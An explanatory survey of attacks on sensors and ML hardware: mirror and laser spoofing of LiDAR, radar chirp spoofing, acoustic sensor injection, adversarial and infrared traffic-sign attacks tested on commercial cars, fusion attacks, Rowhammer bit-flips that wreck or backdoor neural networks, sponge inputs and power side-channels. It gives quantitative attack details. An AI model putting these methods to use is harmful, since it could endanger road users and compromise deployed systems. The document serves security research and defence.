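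Yahia and colleagues tested a mirror attack on a Kia Soul running Autoware. With two mirror tiles, each 30 by 30 cm, the software detected an unknown object. With four it detected a car with 65% confidence, and with six confidence rose to 74%. The vehicle, driving itself at 8 km/h, stopped for the false car. With the mirrors at 30 degrees, the false car appeared only at close range and the vehicle braked abruptly. At 60 degrees it appeared earlier, and the vehicle stopped before reaching the turn. The rear-end collisions that Yahia and colleagues describe happened only in simulation.

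A mirror can also hide objects. In a test with a stationary vehicle and a traffic cone 4 metres away, a 60 by 40 cm mirror in front of the cone made the cone vanish from the scan at every angle tested, and Autoware marked the space as free.

Random timing and pulse codes don't protect against mirror attacks, because the returning pulses are the LiDAR's own and carry the right code. Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera instead. Its images showed nothing warm or cold where the false car seemed to be, and the mirror that hid the cone appeared as a cool rectangle against the road. This method becomes unreliable when the mirror and the road have similar temperatures, and thermal cameras may miss small or distant mirrors.

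### Radar

Most car radars don't time separate pulses. They transmit chirps, radio waves whose frequency rises steadily, and compare each echo with the chirp they are still sending. The echo left the radar earlier, so its frequency is lower, and the difference is

$$f_b = \frac{2Sd}{c}$$

where S is how fast the frequency rises and d is the distance. If the frequency rises by 30 MHz every microsecond, an object 50 metres away gives a difference of 10 MHz.

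The radar calculates speed from how the echo's phase changes between one chirp and the next:

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{4\pi v T}{\lambda}$$

Here v is the speed towards or away from the radar, T is the time between chirps and λ is the wavelength. A car approaching at 10 metres per second moves 0.5 mm in 50 microseconds, which shortens the round trip by 1 mm. At a typical wavelength of 3.9 mm, the phase changes by about 92 degrees.

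An attacker creates a false echo by transmitting a copy of the chirp. As with LiDAR, delaying the copy by 67 nanoseconds adds 10 metres to the measured distance. Lowering its frequency by 2 MHz has the same effect, and raising it by 2 MHz makes the object seem 10 metres closer. The attacker can also change the phase slightly with each chirp to imitate a speed, which has to match the change in distance. If a false car gets 10 metres closer every second but its phase stays constant, a radar that compares the two could detect the contradiction.

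*SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles, describes attackers who know a radar's chirps in advance and others who listen to estimate the chirps' slope and timing. They can make the radar detect false objects, misplace real ones or miss them. A spoofer's signal weakens with distance, and hiding an object takes a signal strong enough to saturate the radar. Some attackers instead use a passive tag, which alters the radar's own reflection without transmitting a signal. *SoK* assesses these attacks by the conditions they require and doesn't compare their success rates.

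Randomising a radar's chirps makes them harder to copy. If the radar's frequency rises by 30 MHz per microsecond and the attacker's by 31, the difference between the two signals drifts by 40 MHz over a 40-microsecond chirp, so the false echo spreads across many distances instead of forming a sharp peak. That energy still adds noise and can hide weak real echoes. Random chirps should therefore work better against false objects than against jamming, much like random timing in LiDAR.

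### Sound and motion sensors

The accelerometers in phones and drones contain a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass lags behind, and a circuit measures its displacement. Gyroscopes keep a similar mass vibrating and measure how rotation pushes it sideways. Sound at the resonant frequency of either mass makes it vibrate strongly, and the circuit registers this vibration as motion.

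A vibration of several thousand hertz looks nothing like the movement of a drone, but sampling can disguise it. A sensor that takes f_s samples a second records a vibration of frequency f as one of frequency

$$f_{\text{false}} = \lvert f - n f_s \rvert$$

where n is the whole number that makes the result smallest. For example, suppose a sensor takes 1,000 samples a second and the attacker plays a 5,001 Hz tone. The mass completes 5.001 vibrations between samples, so each sample catches it only slightly further along in its cycle. The readings then trace a slow wave of 1 Hz, as if someone were gently rocking the device. At exactly 5,000 Hz, every sample catches the mass at the same point, and the reading can become a constant acceleration that doesn't exist.

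A false reading is difficult to hold steady because its frequency depends on the sensor's exact sampling rate. If the sensor's clock runs 0.01% fast, it takes 1,000.1 samples a second instead of 1,000, and a 5,001 Hz tone appears in the readings as a 0.5 Hz wave instead of a 1 Hz one. An attacker has to keep correcting for this to produce a particular movement, but not to make a drone lose its balance.

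A filter has to act before the sensor takes samples. Afterwards, the false 1 Hz wave looks exactly like a real one, and removing it would remove real movement too. Even then, the filter can fail if the vibration is strong enough to overload the amplifier in front of it. If the amplifier cuts off one side of the wave more than the other, the average shifts, and the filter lets this constant error through. Sampling at slightly irregular times also helps, because it turns a smooth false reading into noise.

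*SoK* also lists soundproofing, software that compares readings with a model of the vehicle's motion, and the use of several sensors with different resonant frequencies. Pixhawk, a widely used drone controller, has several such sensors, so a single tone is unlikely to disturb them all equally. An attacker could play several tones, but each needs enough power. *SoK* considers acoustic attacks hard in practice because the source has to be close and well aligned, and background noise, the sensor's mounting and the surrounding material all change the result. According to *SoK*, Shamsi and colleagues recently used powerful pulsed lasers instead of loudspeakers to make gyroscopes vibrate, though only in the laboratory.

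Electromagnetic interference can cause similar errors by entering the sensor's wiring or power supply. The usual defences are shielding and grounding, and soundproofing has no effect on it.

### From a false reading to a vehicle's behaviour

A false reading is dangerous only if it changes what the vehicle does. In a typical self-driving system, an object detector processes each scan, a tracker links detections over time, a predictor estimates where each object will go, and a planner decides whether to brake or steer. *SoK* follows attacks through these stages and records, among other things, how precise each error is and how long it lasts.

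The most obvious attack is to inject a false car directly in front of the vehicle. The false car has to appear very close to cause hard braking, but nearby objects produce dense, detailed point clouds that are hard to fake. *SoK* describes false objects within 5 metres as difficult to create against modern sensors and detectors.

A false car further away can have the same result if it moves. For example, it might appear 30 metres ahead in the next lane and drift towards the vehicle's lane at 1 metre per second. The tracker fills in scans where the detector missed it, and the predictor extends the movement and puts the car in the vehicle's lane three seconds later, so the planner brakes. Tracking and prediction thus make up for the attacker's limited range and reliability. *SoK* considers this approach more feasible, but the attacker has to keep the movement consistent over many scans. In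 one earlier study of attacks on prediction, sustaining an error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

Trackers make hiding an object harder, because they tolerate a few missed detections. An attack that removes a pedestrian from one scan in three may have no effect on driving. Swapping an object's label may take less effort. In the survey's experiment on recorded driving data, changing a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker drop the car and start a new track for the motorcycle. The new track was too short for a prediction, so the system temporarily lost its forecast of the car's movement. The experiment changed the label in software and didn't attack a physical sensor.

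A position error can also cause errors in other parts of the system. In another simulation with the same data, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position made the predictor forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle.

Real driving systems contain checks that simplified test systems leave out. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths the paths of objects before predicting their movement and may make no prediction for slow ones. *SoK* points out that this would block a published attack in which small errors in a parked car's position make it appear to pull out. Combining sensors also makes attacks harder, since a camera may still detect a pedestrian who has vanished from the LiDAR scan. Only four of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against systems that combine sensors.

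## Cameras, and systems that combine sensors

An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera with a small pixel-level perturbation has to print it and put it beside a road, and much of the perturbation is lost before the image reaches the model. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and sunlight and shadow change brightness by far more than the perturbation does. The lens blurs fine detail, and the viewing angle changes as the car moves.

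Distance alone can erase a perturbation. Suppose a sign covers 200 by 200 pixels at 5 metres and 50 by 50 at 20 metres. Each pixel in the distant view then averages a block of 16 pixels from the close view. If the perturbation raises the values of eight pixels in that block by 8 and lowers the other eight by 8, the average change is zero. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), such difficulties led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks weren't a threat.

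### Optimising over random transformations

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of changes that the pattern may undergo on its way to the model, such as rotation, shrinking and noise, and optimises the average result:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

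Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, t a random transformation, y* the label the attacker wants, and P the probability the model assigns to that label. Maximising log P is the same as minimising the usual loss for y*. The function d measures the difference between the two images after transformation, so the limit ε applies to what the camera would record.

The attack cannot average over every possible view, so at each step it draws some random transformations and computes the gradient through them. A fine pattern that cancels out at a distance contributes little to this average, so the search favours coarser patterns. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes a 3D version, which optimises an object's surface texture over many poses before printing it.

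The result depends on how well T matches real conditions. *Beyond Crash* (2026) optimises for the worst conditions instead of the average. In its attack, a car driving ahead of the victim displays a series of patterns that lead the victim to a destination the attacker chose. The attack worked in simulation and on a physical test platform.

### Patches and marked signs

An adversarial patch is a printed area, limited only in size and position, that the attacker can fill with any colours. Researchers divide attacks on road-sign detection into hiding attacks, which stop a model from detecting a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that isn't there.

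*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six such attacks with patches or posters between 2017 and 2024. In 2018, RP₂ used stickers to hide stop signs from detectors. In 2019, SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing") put a small pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range. FTE ("Fooling the Eyes") followed in 2022. Only two of the six papers included a test on a commercial car, and each tested a single model.

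### Attacks through the camera's hardware

Most CMOS image sensors, the usual type in car cameras, expose an image row by row. A lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice brightens some rows and not others, leaving stripes across the picture. Suppose rows start 20 microseconds apart and each is exposed for 200 microseconds. A flash lasting 1 millisecond then reaches about 60 rows. If the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the same flash reaches about 550 rows, and the stripe becomes a broad, faint band. Short exposures therefore help the attacker, but cameras mostly use them in bright surroundings, where the lamp must be strong enough to show up against daylight.

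*Invisible Perturbations* (2020) used the rolling-shutter effect to create adversarial examples with LED lighting. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) found that an attacker can usually work out the necessary timing from a camera's published specifications, and checked its model on two cameras. It then partly simulated the resulting stripes on two video datasets, where they disrupted object detection while distorting the image less than blinding the camera would. A later version of the attack, in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), targets the classifier that reads a sign and hardly affects the detector that finds it, so the car would still detect a sign but misread it.

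Image sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted infrared LEDs on a spinning blade in front of a traffic sign. The moving LEDs draw a disc that the camera records but a driver doesn't notice. The attacker can switch the LEDs on remotely when a particular car approaches.

Kühr and colleagues filmed real signs with a camera module that had no infrared filter, and ran every frame of their 30-second videos through classifiers trained on German signs. The table gives the percentage of frames misclassified with a disc 30 cm across:

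| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop, ConvNeXt | 40.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 km/h limit, ResNet-50 | 3.3 | 76.7 | 100 | 56.0 |
| 30 km/h limit, ConvNeXt | 4.1 | 83.5 | 100 | 100 |

With the LEDs off, both models classified every frame correctly, so the blade itself didn't cause the errors. The camera must expose each image for at least one full rotation to record the whole disc. At 50 rotations per second that takes 20 milliseconds, too long for bright daylight, which limits the attack to dusk and night. An infrared filter on the camera blocks the light, but some driver-assistance systems use infrared-sensitive cameras to see better in the dark.

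*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack with no moving parts, in which an infrared torch shines through a patterned transparent film onto a sign. The equipment cost less than US$50, took a few tens of seconds to set up and worked in bright light. The paper's own detection method caught the attack with an F1 score of up to 99%.

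Optical filters don't stop electromagnetic interference, because the conductors between the image sensor and the processor act as antennas. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) explains that these conductors pick up the most energy when the attacker's frequency matches a resonance of the circuit, and that a stronger signal is more likely to override the real image signal.

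CCD sensors, an older design, may be especially exposed because they move each pixel's charge along a long path before measuring it, and interference can add to the charge on the way. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) notes that fine control requires the attacker to change the signal once per pixel. For a sensor that reads 10 million pixels a second, that means a change every 100 nanoseconds, synchronised with the sensor. The damage is typically cruder, such as the noisy pixels and strips of false colour described in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026). These could disturb a detector but are far from an optimised pattern.

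### Marked signs against commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether published sign attacks work on commercially sold cars. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign.

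They chose hiding attacks and rebuilt RP₂, SIB and FTE, because none of the three had public code. On research models, the rebuilt attacks matched or nearly matched the originals' success rates. They computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a total of 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on a sunny car park roof.

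The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations, two worked all three times and 28 never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unknown models. Their figures were also poor predictors of which attack would succeed. FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8%, failed every time, while RP₂, with a reported rate of 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car.

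Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all sales by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### What a car remembers

The low success rate may be partly because some cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. In every trial, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

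A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If the approach offers m chances and the attack succeeds at chance i with probability f_i, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - f_i)$$

If an attack has five independent chances, each with a 0.5 probability of success, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time because it must work at every chance. An appearing attack succeeds 97% of the time because it needs to work only once. The usual measure, the average over all frames, would be 50% for both.

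Wang and colleagues then remeasured the attacks on research models with printed signs, at distances up to 30 metres. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, success rates were lower under the new measure than under the usual one. RP₂'s fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car that remembers signs it has detected would have had time to read it. When the attacks were transferred to other models, SIB's hiding attack had a success rate of 12.4% and its appearing attack 64.2%.

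The formula assumes the chances are independent. But a pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next, since the light and angle have barely changed, so the formula probably overestimates how hard hiding is and underestimates how hard appearing is. Memory also can't fully explain the road tests, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks it faced, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it.

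A later test supports the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that resemble graffiti or logos but which detectors classify as traffic signs. They drove two commercial cars past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, and cleared the cars' memory between runs. The false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning, appeared on the car's display 97% of the time. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the posters for real signs, while 90% took genuine signs to be real.

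The two studies share authors, so this isn't an independent replication. Because it also didn't repeat the hiding attacks, the finding that they rarely work on commercial cars still rests mainly on the original four.

Memory has a less obvious effect when a car misreads a sign, as with the infrared disc. On the speed-limit sign, the disc worked far better at 10 metres or more than at 5, so an approaching car could misread the sign at first and then read it correctly. Wang and colleagues note that the outcome of such an attack depends on whether the later reading replaces the earlier one, and they leave that question to future work.

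### One object against several sensors

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual argument for fusion, which means combining data from several sensors. If the attacker leaves even one sensor alone, some fusion method can recover the right answer from it. The sensors also respond to different things. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects LiDAR. An attacker could use a sticker for the camera and a laser for the LiDAR, but this costs more and requires precise timing.

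Cao and colleagues attacked systems that combine a camera and a LiDAR by changing an object's shape, which affects both sensors. They took a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how each sensor would see it. They then used gradients to move the points on its surface until the fusion software from Apollo and Autoware no longer detected it. The attack required full knowledge of that software.

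The altered objects went undetected more than 91% of the time in recorded driving scenes. A LiDAR on a real vehicle missed a 3D-printed one in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene with both sensors, a printed object went undetected by both at 85% to 90% of positions. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, dropped the need for full knowledge. A language model edits a text description of a pedestrian, for example by adding a bag or changing the clothes, and a generator turns the description into a 3D figure. The detectors' confidence scores then guide the next edit, with 800 queries per scene. All of this took place in simulation, with the figures inserted into recorded driving data:

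| What the figure was optimised against | Missed by camera detector | Missed by camera-LiDAR detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary generated figure) | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Camera detector only | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% |
| Camera-LiDAR detector only | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |

A second detector of a different kind protected well against an attacker who hadn't prepared for it, but much less well against one who could query both detectors.

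Adding radar to cameras and LiDAR doesn't necessarily prevent attacks. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an object with a smooth metal surface that deflects radar, a colour patch that targets the camera and reflective properties that interfere with LiDAR. It also covers the frustum attack, which injects false LiDAR points in a direction where the camera already detects an object. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so the two sensors' data look consistent even though the false points are at the wrong distance.

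### When one sensor dominates

Attackers may not need to deceive every sensor if the fusion model relies mostly on one. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) simulated placing an object with a specially designed shape and texture on a car's roof. The object hid the car from camera-LiDAR models more than half the time, and the camera data contributed more to this than the LiDAR data did.

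The imbalance is greater between cameras and radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five fusion models on recorded data, corrupting one sensor at a time. For one depth-estimation model, strong vertical motion blur in the camera image raised the average error from 2.04 to 10.42, while removing 70% of the radar points raised it only to 2.09. For an object detector called CRN, the same blur cut average precision by a quarter, while the loss of radar points cut it by about 3%. An attacker could cause such blur by directing sound at a camera's stabiliser.

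These corruptions were general and not optimised against the models, so they don't measure the worst an attacker could do through either sensor, but they do show that the models make little use of radar. Object detectors of this type commonly propose objects from the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match. A false radar echo that matches no proposed object therefore has little effect, as does a true echo from a car that the camera missed. The models resist radar attacks largely because they use radar so little, which also means that radar can't compensate when the camera fails.

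### When a second sensor helps

The benefit of combining sensors also depends on the rule for combining their results. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software compares the results. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera 60% of the time and from the LiDAR 10% of the time, independently. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the system misses the pedestrian 6% of the time. If the system requires both, it misses the pedestrian 64% of the time. But accepting a detection from either sensor also makes the system brake more often for objects that aren't there, because a false detection by one sensor is enough.

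The 6% figure assumes independent errors, but Cao and colleagues' cone violates that assumption because its shape deceives both sensors. Fusion helps most when an attack on one sensor leaves the other's data intact and the software gives the other sensor enough weight to change the result. *SoK*, the survey of 121 papers, models this by letting an attack continue past fusion only if its error dominates the combined output.

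A second sensor is a useful check only if it measures the property under attack. LiDAR can confirm that a pedestrian is there, but it is poorly suited to reading the number on a speed-limit sign. Wang and colleagues examined the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source other than the camera. For speed-limit signs, an up-to-date map of speed limits would be a more useful check than another sensor.

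## Computing hardware: number formats, memory faults and energy use

A doorbell camera that detects people may run its model on a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer with very little memory. Developers usually quantise the model to make it fit, replacing its 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers. This makes the model smaller and faster, often with little loss of accuracy, but it also changes how perturbations affect the model.

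### How rounding affects small perturbations

An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values. One layer of a model might use them to represent numbers from −6.40 to 6.35 in steps of 0.05, so the chip stores 0.51 as 0.50. Rounding erases a perturbation that raises 0.51 to 0.52, because the stored value is still 0.50. If the perturbation raises 0.51 to 0.53, the stored value becomes 0.55, so rounding enlarges a change of 0.02 to 0.05.

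Rounding also hinders gradient attacks because it produces a step function, whose slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps. Attackers can try to estimate the slope by changing the input slightly and querying the model, but the output often stays the same.

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) measured the effect with models for microcontroller boards. Their image classifier, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, was 88.3% accurate at full precision and 87.5% accurate with 8-bit numbers. The table gives its accuracy under attack, in per cent. The last column is for attacks they computed on the full-precision model and transferred to the 8-bit one.

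| Attack | Full-precision model | 8-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (random search using confidence scores) | 6.1 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| ZOO (gradient estimated from confidence scores) | 24.7 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| Boundary (uses labels only) | 7.7 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
| DeepFool (needs exact gradients) | 6.6 | – | 78.4 |
| AutoAttack (includes improved versions of PGD) | 7.1 | – | 9.8 |

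The transferred Square and ZOO attacks show that damaging perturbations exist for the quantised model, even though the direct attacks failed to find them. Running only the direct attacks would wrongly suggest that quantisation had made the model robust. This is gradient masking, which also made neural 5G receivers look robust.

Costa and Pinto also conclude that quantisation moves inputs further from the decision boundary. The Boundary attack needed perturbations with an average ℓ₂ norm of 1.38 against the 8-bit model, compared with 0.19 at full precision. But AutoAttack's transferred perturbations had an average norm of 0.17 and still reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy to chance. Most images must therefore be much closer to the boundary than 1.38.

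DeepFool and Boundary search for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, so their adversarial examples lie just across the decision boundary. Rounding can easily move them back, which probably explains why they transferred so poorly. Costa and Pinto also attribute the poor transfer to gradients that point in different directions in the two models. That can't be the whole explanation, because they found no similarity between the gradients of the full-precision and 16-bit classifiers, yet AutoAttack transferred between those two almost perfectly.

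Attackers often can't get the full-precision original of an 8-bit model. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate using 50,000 queries to an 8-bit image classifier that returned only labels. The surrogate agreed with the classifier on about five images in six. PGD perturbations computed on the surrogate, which changed no pixel by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, cut the classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. A person detector was harder to fool, and the best attack lowered its accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%.

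The attack worked about as well on the full-precision classifier, whose accuracy fell from 84.8% to 40.2%, although Huckelberry and colleagues present it as specific to quantised hardware. Quantisation mainly weakened the older attacks they used for comparison. One of these, the Square attack in the table, also had a perturbation limit about a third as large as the new attack's.

The 50,000 queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours on three commercial microcontroller boards. The attacker needs temporary physical access to the board to replace the camera's images with their own. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest printing the perturbations on stickers or clothing, but they tested only digital images.

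### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also change the stored model instead of the input. The damage depends on which bit changes. In the 16-bit floating-point format, 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110. Changing the first of these to 1 turns 0.5 into 32,768, which can swamp everything else the layer computes. Changing the last bit of the fraction alters the number by about a thousandth of its value.

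The usual method of causing memory faults is Rowhammer. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. A program that repeatedly reads certain rows of cells makes some cells in neighbouring rows lose enough charge to change value. The attacker therefore has to run a program on the same machine as the model.

*DeepHammer* (2020), an early attack on quantised models, first scans the memory for cells that can flip. It then uses gradients to rank the model's bits by how much damage flipping each one would do, and picks a chain of bits that can be flipped using those cells. The attacker needs the exact weights and some test data.

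In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that Rowhammer also works on the separate graphics processors (GPUs) that run many large models. They tested four sections of an NVIDIA A6000's memory for about 30 hours each and found only eight bits they could flip. Even so, flipping the top exponent bit of one weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to below 0.5%. The attacker didn't need to choose the weight carefully. When they moved each of five models to random positions in memory, the most damaging flip in eight attempts removed more than 99% of the model's accuracy on average. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect.

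This attacker shared the GPU with the victim and could influence where the victim's data was stored in memory. The attack also required error correction to be off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the memory repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but it slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

Error correction is no longer a sufficient defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more intense hammering pattern that flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPUs with error correction off. With error correction on, the attack still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000, and each such error shuts down the GPU until someone resets it. The researchers also used errors of this kind to gain full control of the computer.

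Quantisation should limit the damage from a flipped bit in a weight, because one flip changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. Quantised models still keep a few numbers in a wider format, such as the biases (constants added to each layer's results). One flip in a 32-bit bias can change it by more than a billion steps, although the steps are smaller. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, found that one random flip among the wide numbers of the image classifier ResNet18 lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points. The median effect of a random flip among its 8-bit weights was zero.

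The CoarseHammer attack can use a bit flip anywhere in the model's wide numbers, so the attacker needs to know the model's structure but not its weights or any data. On memory with few flippable cells, it is also much easier to carry out than an attack that must flip one exact bit. If one bit in 100 million can flip, an attacker who scans a gigabyte has about a 0.3% chance of finding a suitable cell for one exact bit. CoarseHammer's chance of landing at least one flip was about 95% or higher on all six image and speech models tested.

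On a real server, CoarseHammer took 24 to 32 seconds, compared with 66 to 96 for DeepHammer. CoarseHammer reduced a small person detector's accuracy from 85.4% to 50.2% (guessing gives 50%) and a spoken-command recogniser's from 92.0% to 9.0%. A defence that clips extreme values inside the network didn't lower the attack's success rate, because 8-bit models already clip them at nearly the same limits.

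### Planting a hidden fault with one bit

A ruined model is easy to notice, so attackers who want to stay hidden can instead plant a backdoor, which causes errors only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) planted one by flipping 10 of a model's 2.2 million bits.

OneFlip, from *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* by Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), plants a backdoor in a full-precision model by flipping one bit. It looks for a weight in the last layer that would increase moderately if one exponent bit were flipped, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. It then computes a faint trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding that weight. If the neuron outputs 10, the flip raises its contribution to the score for the attacker's chosen label from 7.5 to 15, which can be enough to make the model choose that label.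 Ordinary inputs activate the neuron less, so they usually keep their labels. The trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.06 percentage points.

The attacker needs the model's weights, a few sample inputs, a program running on the same machine and a way to put the trigger into later inputs. The project's web page, George Mason University's *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), lists two tested machines, one with DDR3 memory and one with DDR4. The attack also needs a vulnerable memory cell in the right place. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from chip to chip, so a backdoor that works on one device may fail on another.

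These Rowhammer tests all used servers, workstations or similar computers. The microcontrollers that Costa and Pinto describe have flash memory and static RAM instead of DRAM, so Rowhammer doesn't work on them. They also can't run a Unix-like operating system, which makes it harder for an attacker to start a second program. Larger computers near the sensor, with DRAM and software from several sources, are more exposed.

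### Inputs that drain the battery

Some attacks leave a model's answer correct but increase the time or energy needed to compute it. A sponge example is an input optimised to maximise that time or energy. It works only if the amount of computation depends on the input. Many microcontroller programs perform the same multiplications for every image, so sponge examples have little effect on them. Some accelerators, however, save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a sponge example reduces this saving by making more of the values inside the network non-zero.

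The energy use of spiking neural networks depends even more on the input, because their neurons communicate in pulses and each pulse uses energy. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) estimated energy use on Intel's Loihi chip by counting operations and assuming that each uses 23.6 trillionths of a joule. For a network that recognises hand gestures, sponge inputs computed one at a time raised the energy per classification from 8.98 to 22.22 millijoules. A universal perturbation, which is the same for every input, raised it only to 9.79 millijoules.

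Suppose the device classifies one gesture a second and has a 10,000-joule battery that powers nothing else. The battery would last 12.9 days without an attack, 11.8 days with the universal perturbation and 5.2 days with individually computed inputs. The attacker would have to supply those inputs continuously. A real device also uses energy for its sensor and radio, so the relative loss of battery life would be smaller.

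An attacker who can tamper with training can make a model use more energy on every input. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, found that this could cancel almost all the benefit of a hardware accelerator. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) tested the attack on phone processors. Energy use rose on the newer Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 but hardly changed on the older 845, which has less advanced AI hardware. The attack may therefore increase energy use more on more efficient chips.

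*Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes a defence that stops any computation exceeding a set limit on energy or time. This protects the battery, but the device gets no answer for that input, which could be as harmful as a wrong answer in a pedestrian detector.

### Reading a model from its power use

A chip also reveals something about its model while running it. *NNReArch* (2022) gives the current that a circuit draws as its signals switch between 0 and 1:

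$$I(t) = \frac{C\, V f\, D(t)}{2}$$

Here C is the capacitance of the active wires, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and D(t) the rate at which signals switch. Only D depends on the operations and the data, so the current and the electromagnetic field it produces vary with the computation.

An attacker can record these changes with a probe. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes how to interpret the recording. Convolution layers produce repetitive patterns, and some activation functions produce sharp spikes. The attacker can count the patterns to find the number of layers, and use their durations to help estimate the layers' sizes.

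Recovering the weights takes more work. The attacker feeds in known inputs and measures the power used. They then guess a weight and predict the power used by each multiplication, often from the number of 1s in the binary result. With an input of 3, a weight of 5 gives 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four 1s, while a weight of 4 gives 12, or 1100, which has two. Over many inputs, the predictions from the correct weight should match the measurements best.

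Recovering a neural network from power and timing measurements is easiest on simple chips that do one thing at a time. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) cites an attack that used such measurements to recover networks from three microcontroller platforms. Accelerators perform many multiplications at once, so their signals overlap. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack that recovered weights from one highly parallel accelerator, but only for the simplest filters in the first two layers.

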